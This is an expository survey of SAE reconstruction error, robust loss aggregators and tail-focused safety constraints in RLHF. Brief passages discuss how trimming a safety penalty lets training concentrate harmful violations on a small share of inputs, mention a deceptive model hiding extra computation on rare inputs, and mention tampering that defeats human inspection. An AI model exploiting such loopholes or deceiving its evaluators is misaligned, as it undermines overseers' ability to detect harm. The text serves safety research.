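Of the nine models in this test, Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest total error and the highest content error. Anyone who used the standard score to decide which model's activations an SAE had captured best would have picked the one whose content was captured worst. Total and content error also differ widely in DINOv2-base, an image model, where the SAEs left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34% of the content.

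The language model depends on the dominant direction, even though it may hold little content. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along this direction with the overall average, Llama-3.1-8B's loss in predicting the next token rose from 2.60 to 4.61 and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 2.58 to 8.44. When they used the average for each position in the text instead, Llama's loss returned to 2.60, so in that model the direction seems to carry hardly any information beyond position. Qwen's loss was still 4.44, so in Qwen the direction also carries other information.

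### Unstable features

Researchers often rank an SAE's features by importance, measured by how much the language model's loss rises when they set a feature to zero. Delisle and Tan found that the top-ranked features were much less likely than features overall to reappear in a second SAE trained from a different random starting point, although important features should reappear. In GPT-2, only about 5% of the 50 most important features had a close match in the second SAE, compared with 47% of all features. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 6% and 48%.

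The explanation is again that different solutions fit equally well. An SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction exactly with one feature that points along it, or with two features that lean away from it on opposite sides so that their sideways parts cancel. The SAEs in this experiment could use at most 64 features for each token, but the objective did not penalize the features' strengths, so nothing in it favoured the simpler solution, and each run ended with a different combination.

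This also explains why the unstable features look so important. Suppose two features point 80 degrees away from the dominant direction, on opposite sides, and together reconstruct a signal of length 1 along it. Each must have a strength of 2.88. Removing both leaves an error of length 1, but removing only one leaves an error of length 2.88, because the other's sideways part is no longer cancelled. The ranking therefore mostly measures this loss of cancellation. In GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, removing only the sideways parts of the top features reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage done by removing those features entirely.

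A regularizer that penalizes total strength should break the tie in favour of the single aligned feature, which has a strength of 1, because the two leaning features have a combined strength of 5.76. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top features that matched across separate runs from 6% to 95% and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%. However, 73% of the top features still leaned away from the dominant direction, so replacing leaning features with aligned ones was not the main reason the runs agreed.

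### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from every activation before training the SAE, then add it back to the SAE's output. The language model still receives the signal it needs, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct it. In models whose top features had been less stable than the rest, the share of them with a match rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%.

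The other benefits depend heavily on the model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the unexplained content fell from 33.0% to 21.8%, and the rise in loss when the SAE's output replaced the model's activations was 44% smaller. In the other eight models, the unexplained content fell by only 1% to 5% of its previous value. The improvement probably comes from freeing features for other uses, since the ordinary SAEs in three of the models used about 63 of their 64 features on the dominant direction for tokens with massive activations.

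The change made the features more useful in only some ways. Another language model described the top features more accurately in five of the eight models tested, but less accurately in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The scores of classifiers that used 20 features to recognize a text's topic or sentiment changed by less than one percentage point on average. Between a third and just over half of all features in the dictionary still had no match in another run.

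If an existing SAE's importance ranking omits features that point even slightly along the dominant direction, the top of the ranking becomes about as stable as it does with retraining. This excludes less than 4% of the features. Reconstruction error does not improve, because the SAE itself stays the same.

### Outlier positions and an outlier direction

Massive activations often occur at the first token, so dropping that token might be a simpler solution. The table shows the percentage of variance along the dominant direction before and after the token is dropped.

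| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B has an outlier position, a token in each text with an extreme activation, and no direction dominates the variance once that token is removed. Qwen-2.5-7B has an outlier direction, which dominates the variance at later positions too. Removing unusually long activations reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. On Qwen-2.5-7B tokens whose activations were less than ten times the typical length, the SAEs left 1.4% of the total variance unexplained but 28% of the content.

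The third row shows that even Llama's result depends on how the text is prepared. Llama's input normally begins with a special start marker, and the massive activation occurs there. Without the marker, dropping the first token barely helps, presumably because the massive activation then occurs at other tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, all special tokens have to be dropped, which lowers the share from 77% to 15%. Dropping only the first position lowers it to 67%.

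Many developers already exclude such tokens. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections of SAEs, leave out start-of-text and end-of-text markers and padding. Their content error is typically 2% to 5% higher than their total error. Gemma Scope 2 makes the same exclusions, but its content error is about twice the total. The developers of Qwen Scope removed extremely long activations during training. On all tokens, the content error of its SAEs for the early and middle layers is 92 to 220 times the total, but the two are almost equal when the longest 0.8% of activations are excluded.

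Excluding tokens from training is safe only if users of the SAE exclude them too. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 without the activations with the largest norms. These SAEs were slightly better than the standard ones on ordinary tokens, but their total squared error on all tokens was 3.5 times the variance, which is worse than using the average activation every time. Replacing all of GPT-2's activations with the output of these SAEs gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAEs.

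### Cosine scoring

An activation's length also affects which features an SAE uses. A standard SAE selects features by their scores, each of which is the inner product of the activation with a learned vector $w_i$, so doubling the activation's length without changing its direction doubles every score. But most current language models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer processes them, so length affects the model much less than it affects the SAE.

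Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tested this by exchanging either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Exchanging the directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much, as measured by KL divergence. They therefore proposed a score that is proportional, apart from an added constant, to

$$\|x\|^{a}\cos(x,w_i),$$

where $x$ is the activation relative to a learned centre and training chooses the exponent $a$. With $a=1$ this is the usual score, and with $a=0$ the length has no effect. When all features shared one exponent, training settled on about 0.26. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

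In Qwen3-8B, SAEs with the new score explained the same 77% of the variance as standard ones but had more recognizable features. When each of eight classification tasks used only its best feature, average accuracy rose from 66.7% with the standard SAE to about 81% with the new one. Many of the standard SAE's features seem to detect an activation's length instead of its content. Its features with no counterpart in the new SAE were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest quarter.

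The selection rule makes this worse. These SAEs keep a fixed total number of active features across all the tokens in a batch, choosing those with the highest scores. Long activations have higher scores for every feature, so they use more of that total and leave less for other tokens. Features that represent content are then seldom active and learn little. But the new score also helped when each token had its own quota of features, so competition within a batch is not the only cause.

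Naihin and Stambler also reweighted the loss so that long and short activations had equal influence on the gradient, but this barely narrowed the gap in accuracy. Changing the aggregator is therefore not enough when large values have already determined which features are active.

Rescaling does not solve the problem that Delisle and Tan describe. When they scaled every activation to the same length before training, the content error did not improve in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. A massive activation still points along the dominant direction after rescaling. The other remedy, removing that direction, made the top features more stable but hardly changed their classification accuracy.

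The cosine score does not improve every measure. When a language model judged how well it could describe individual features, roughly 20% were interpretable in both the standard and the new SAEs. On sentiment, the standard SAE was 3.5 percentage points more accurate. Naihin and Stambler suggest that the length of an activation carries useful information for that task. If so, a score that mostly ignores length discards some of that information along with the noise.

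## When the extreme cases are the ones that matter

Ignoring large values is most dangerous when they come from a safety penalty and mark harmful answers. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2023) lists several ways a model with the best possible average loss can still fail. It can do badly on rare classes or under-represented groups, after a change in the data, or in a rare catastrophe. The mean gives such cases little weight because they are rare, and trimming can remove them altogether.

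### Minimizing the maximum loss

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, argue for training on the largest loss instead of the average. Their example is a face detector. From ordinary photographs it can learn that a face is roughly oval and has eyes, a nose and a mouth. But a watermelon is also oval and may have marks that look like eyes. If one training image in 1,000 is misleading like this, a detector can get every misleading image wrong and still have an average error of only 0.1%. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a maximum loss below 1 means the detector is right on every training image.

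A small number of rare images can be enough to learn from because the ordinary images have already ruled out most detectors. Suppose each remaining detector checks for some subset of four features: eyes, nose, mouth and skin colour. The right detector requires all four, and each of the 15 others is wrong on at least an eighth of the rare images. The probability that a given wrong detector gets all 60 rare images in a sample right is at most $(7/8)^{60}$, or about 0.0003. The chance that any of the 15 does so is at most 0.5%, so 60 rare images are enough to identify the right detector if training fits all of them.

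Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove a general version. To get an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on both ordinary and rare examples, the number of training examples needed is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon}+\frac{V_1}{c\,\lambda_2}.$$

Here $\lambda_2$ is the share of rare examples, $V$ measures how varied the possible models are, and $V_1$ measures this for only the models that do well on ordinary examples. The constant $c$ marks a gap in their errors on rare examples, each of which is either at most $\varepsilon$ or above $c$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\lambda_2=0.001$ and $c=1/8$, the formula gives $100V+8{,}000V_1$. Collecting enough rare examples to learn from them alone would take about $100{,}000V$.

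Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's training method is a game between two algorithms, one of which picks examples for the other to learn from. Half of the picks are random, and the rest favour examples with high losses. In a test on face detection, this method made no training errors after 30 passes through the data and had a test error of 0.14%. Ordinary training still had a training error of 0.13% after 14,000 passes, and a test error of 0.35%. By then the network misclassified only one training image in 769, so it could learn little from most random batches of 64. However, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler had first removed every image that another trained network got wrong. This made a perfect fit possible, so the test doesn't show how the method handles outliers.

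A single outlier can make the result of minimizing the maximum loss meaningless. If two copies of an image have opposite labels, every detector gets one of them wrong, so all detectors have a maximum loss of 1 and the objective can't rank them. Unbounded losses have a similar problem. Holland and Tanabe point out that for any estimate of a Gaussian variable's mean, the largest possible squared error is infinite.

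Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest two remedies, and both assume that outliers are scarcer than rare examples. One is to train on a random sample small enough to miss the outliers. In their example, this has a 97% chance of working if there are about 4,600 rare examples for every outlier, which is a demanding condition. The other is to ignore up to $K$ examples and minimize the maximum loss over the rest. For any given model, the best examples to ignore are those with the $K$ largest losses, so the objective becomes the $(K+1)$-th largest loss, which is a quantile.

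### Distributionally robust training

Distributionally robust training replaces the single worst example with the worst reweighting of the data:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\in Q}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $Q$ is a set of allowed weights that each add up to 1. If $Q$ contains every possible set of weights, this is the maximum loss. With every weight capped at $1/\alpha$ times its usual value, it is CVaR again. If the designer knows which group each example belongs to, $Q$ can contain one set of weights per group, and training then minimizes the average loss of the worst group.

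The CVaR version can protect groups that nobody has identified. The CVaR of the worst 1% allows weights to be multiplied by up to 100, which is enough to put all the weight on any group that makes up at least 1% of the data. This CVaR is therefore at least as high as the average loss of any such group. Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent*, caution that this approach works only if the designer makes the objective sensitive enough to the tail.

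The worst 1% may also consist of errors in the data. In 2021, Zhai and colleagues proposed DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), which drops the largest losses in each batch and applies the worst-case reweighting to the rest. With CVaR, this is essentially the ranked range described earlier. The table shows an invented example with 10,000 images, in which model A does poorly on the rare group, model B does well on it, and model C has memorized the wrong labels.

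| | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on 9,900 ordinary images | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| Loss on 90 images from a rare group | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | |
| Loss on 10 mislabelled images | 100 | 100 | 1 | |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 | A |
| Mean without the largest 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | A |
| Maximum | 100 | 100 | 5 | C |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 14.5 | 10.5 | 4.6 | C |
| Drop 10, average the next 90 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.6 | B |

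Only the last aggregator selects the model that handles the rare group. The number of examples to drop can be a rough guess, since any number from 7 to 98 selects the same model. But if the rare group had been smaller than the number of mislabelled images, no cut-off by rank could have removed the errors and kept the group.

Holland and Hamada try to avoid extremes in both directions by rewarding losses that lie close together. They first transform each loss so that values below the median count as the median and any excess above it counts double. They then minimize the average of

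$$\sqrt{(L_i-\eta)^2+1}-1,$$

where $L_i$ is the transformed loss and $\eta$ is a target. Training lowers a loss when $L_i$ is above the target and can raise it when $L_i$ is below. The function is nearly straight far from the target, as in Huber's loss, so no example gets more than twice its usual weight.

One experiment tested the method on images with six levels of added noise. The noisiest images were rare, but each level counted equally in the final score. With a large network, the method beat ordinary training and was competitive with SharpDRO, a robust method that is given each image's noise level. With a small network, every robust method scored below ordinary training, and SharpDRO did worst by far.

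Holland and Hamada suggest that SharpDRO may have emphasized images too corrupted for a small network to learn anything general from. The losses at different noise levels also overlapped much more in the small network, which makes the choice of the worst level close to arbitrary. Each result comes from three runs with one kind of noise, but the results suggest that emphasizing hard examples can backfire when the model can't fit them.

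### What trimming leaves free

Suppose a designer trims a safety penalty by dropping the largest fraction $e$ of per-example values, because the classifier that measures harm sometimes makes mistakes. Model A has a penalty of zero on every input. Model B has penalties of any size on at most a fraction $e$ of inputs and zero on the rest. Trimming removes all of B's nonzero penalties, so both models have a trimmed penalty of zero, and the model with the lower task loss has the lower total loss no matter how heavily the penalty is weighted.

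With 10,000 inputs and $e=1\%$, B can do anything on 100 of them. If each violation lowers the task loss on its input by 0.5, B's average loss falls by 0.005, which gives it the lower objective. With the ordinary mean, a penalty of 1,000 per violation and a weight of 0.1, the violations would add 1 to B's objective, far more than the 0.005 they save.

The rule doesn't fix in advance which inputs it will drop, so the objective is lowest when the violations fall on the inputs where they reduce the task loss the most. Training can produce this pattern without any planning by the model. If all other penalties are zero, even a slight violation is among the largest 1% and has no gradient against it, so training can make it gradually worse. A fixed threshold gives more protection at the start, because there is still a gradient against a violation until its penalty passes the threshold.

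Trimming within batches closes part of the loophole. If 1% of inputs have violations and the rule drops the largest penalty in each batch of 100, about 26% of batches contain two or more violations, and the rule removes only one of them. On average, a little over a third of all violations still count toward the loss.

Other robust aggregators leave different amounts free:

- The median frees just under half of the inputs.
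- The 0.95 quantile frees 5%.
- Median-of-means with many random blocks of 100 frees about 0.7%, the share at which half of the blocks contain a violation.
- Capping each penalty does not free any input, but beyond the cap a worse violation adds nothing.

Whether trimming extreme values does harm depends on what the penalty measures. If the direct translator takes a long time on ten questions, trimming those times does no harm, but the same trimming would also hide a deceptive model that takes an extra 1,000 steps on one input in 10,000.

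### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

A constraint on the average has the opposite fault, because very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. In Safe RLHF, a common method, one model scores how helpful an answer is and another gives it a cost for harm, with costs above zero counting as unsafe. Training maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out that two answers with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero although one answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

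Their alternative penalizes $\max(C,0)$ for each answer, where $C$ is the answer's cost. A very safe answer then counts as 0 and can't offset unsafe ones. The penalty's weight rises, up to a cap, as long as training produces unsafe answers. The table compares this method with Safe RLHF.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe by cost model (%) | Safe by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | before | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 |
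| Alpaca-7B | average constraint | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | penalty per answer | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | before | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | average constraint | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | penalty per answer | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

The new method also lowered the average cost, so some of its advantage may come from stronger pressure against harm in general. The Alpaca comparison is more informative because the average costs are close. The share of unsafe answers still fell from 9.4% to 3.9%. In a more direct test, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training made the model safer with the new penalty but not with the average constraint.

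### Tail constraints in language-model training

A low average cost can hide failures on individual examples, even when no cost is negative. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a limit of $\mu$ on the average cost still allows a share $\alpha$ of examples to have costs above a threshold $\tau$, as long as $\alpha\tau<\mu$. With a limit of 0.1, for example, almost 10% of the examples can have costs above 1.

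They therefore limit the number of failures instead. When a company fine-tunes a model on new data, the model's log loss on a known safe answer may rise by some amount $\Delta$. Their constraint allows $\Delta$ to exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of the safety examples. By itself, this would leave the same loophole as trimming, since the increases within that 5% could be any size.

A count has no useful gradient, so in training they replace it with an upper bound, the average of $\max(1+10(\Delta-0.1),\,0)$, which simplifies to $10\max(\Delta,0)$. Training therefore enforces a limit of 0.005 on the average increase, with decreases counted as zero, much like the penalty of Peng and colleagues. This closes the loophole but lets outliers dominate again. With 5,000 safety examples, an increase of 25 on one of them is enough to reach the limit.

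Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method by fine-tuning three models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. On a sentiment task, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from Qwen-3.5-4B from 35.0% to 54.6%, while their method left it at 34.0%, the lowest of the eight methods. For Qwen-3.5-9B, two rival methods had slightly lower shares of harmful answers than theirs, and the 90th percentile of estimated harm rose from 0.781 to 0.836 with their method, compared with 0.771 for the rival method SafeLoRA. None of the comparisons used the same algorithm with an average constraint, so they don't show how much the tail constraint contributed.

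Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare an average constraint with several others more directly. Their method compares the trained model's costs with a reference model's at each quantile, weights the differences as the designer chooses, and requires a minimum total improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with each weighting and with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. Positive numbers in the table's third and fourth columns favour the new method, but the two columns use different scales, so only their signs are comparable. The last column shows results on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

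| Weighting | Safe answers (%) | Average cost against Safe RLHF | Weighted cost against Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93 | | | |
| Equal weights | 92 ± 5 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0 / 39.8 |
| One quantile | 88 ± 10 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6 / 31.8 |
| CVaR | 97 ± 0 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6 / 24.9 |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1 | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0 / 19.9 |

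The CVaR model had a worse average cost than Safe RLHF but a better tail cost, so which model ranks higher depends on which of the two measures is used. The CVaR model also gave safe answers more often, though its answers were less helpful. On HarmBench, its lead was smaller than the variation between the three runs. The single-quantile model did badly on the original prompts, perhaps because a single quantile ignores costs in the rest of the distribution.

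In theory, a model can meet the constraint even as its average cost rises, because the constraint adds up the improvements at quantiles where the trained model is better but doesn't subtract the losses where it is worse. Suppose the reference model's costs are all 0 and the trained model's are −20 on 60% of answers and 100 on the other 40%. With equal weights, the counted improvement is 12, which meets the required 10, although the average cost has risen to 28. Chittepu and colleagues say that the uncounted part typically shrinks towards zero as training proceeds.

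*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports what happens when training and evaluation use different levels of CVaR. The table shows scores for Pythia-70M, a very small model, after training with an existing CVaR method on either the worst 10% or the worst 90% of answers. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Trained on | Score on worst 20% | Score on worst 80% |
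|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Avoiding harm | worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive film reviews | worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | worst 10% | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Avoiding toxic text | worst 90% | −0.292 | −0.094 |

On the two safety tasks, training on the worst answers improved the tail a lot and the broader score slightly. On film reviews the ranking reversed, but the difference of 0.10 on the worst 80% is smaller than the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes the desired level as an input. It scored 8.54 on the worst 20% for harm, close to the 8.58 of a model trained for that level alone.

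The CVaR in these experiments covers the worst answers to each prompt, and training then averages over prompts, so a prompt whose answers are all harmful gets no extra weight. Chittepu and colleagues pool the costs from all prompts, so their CVaR can give such a prompt more weight.

### Telling a measurement fault from a real harm

Suppose the direct translator's penalties were harm scores from an automatic classifier: 0.5 for most answers and 1,000 for ten of them. The ten answers could be instructions for making a poison, or harmless lists of numbers that the classifier misclassifies. The scores are the same in both cases, so any aggregator gives the same result. Several checks can show how much that result depends on the ten answers, but someone has to read the answers or take new measurements to find out what they are.

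A quick first check is the share of the total score that comes from the top 1% of answers. Here it is 67%, compared with 1% if all the scores were equal. A high share means that a few answers determine the average, but they may not affect the comparison between two models, since both may have the same extreme scores on the same inputs. A low share is weak evidence of safety, because the sample may have missed the extremes. If scores can be negative, the total may be close to zero, which makes the share meaningless, so it is better to use only the positive part of each score.

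A designer can test whether the extremes determine the ranking by removing the $k$ inputs that most favour the current winner from both models' evaluations, and raising $k$ until the ranking changes. In the example, six removals are enough, as with trimming, so the choice between the models depends on whether a handful of scores are right. If it took thousands of removals, a few faulty scores could not explain the result. But this test can't detect a harm that is absent from the sample.

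Comparing aggregators shows whether the designer's choice among them matters. If one model's cost is lower at every quantile, which Chittepu and colleagues call first-order stochastic dominance, then the mean, median, CVaR and maximum all favour it. When the aggregators disagree, as they do about the CVaR model and Safe RLHF, the designer has to decide whether the tail or the average matters more. Agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because every aggregator uses the same scores and a systematic error would affect them all.

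Fresh samples can mean new measurements of the same answers or new inputs. If a timing glitch caused an extreme value, measuring again will probably give a normal one. But a classifier that always misreads lists of numbers will repeat its mistake, so a score that persists can still be wrong.

Testing on new inputs shows whether the problem occurs more widely, but detecting rare harms requires large samples. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a fresh sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 30,000 inputs.

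*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit, then formally tests whether it meets the actual limit with high confidence. This guards against an unlucky sample, but the limit applies to the expected cost, so very safe answers can still offset unsafe ones.

Reading the extreme cases is the most direct check, and ten answers don't take long. But it works only if the reader can recognize the harm, and ARC doubts that readers can when a robber has tampered with the camera. Reading the highest-scoring answers can also expose only false alarms, not harmful answers that the classifier scored as safe, which may be common. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the cost model rated 96% of the final Alpaca model's answers safe, while GPT-4 rated only 72% safe, although the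 two judged partly different prompts. A random sample of low-scoring answers therefore needs reading too.

If the ten scores turn out to be faulty, the designer can correct them or exclude those ten specific inputs. Trimming the top 0.1% of scores would give the same average for now, but after the next round of training it might remove real violations.
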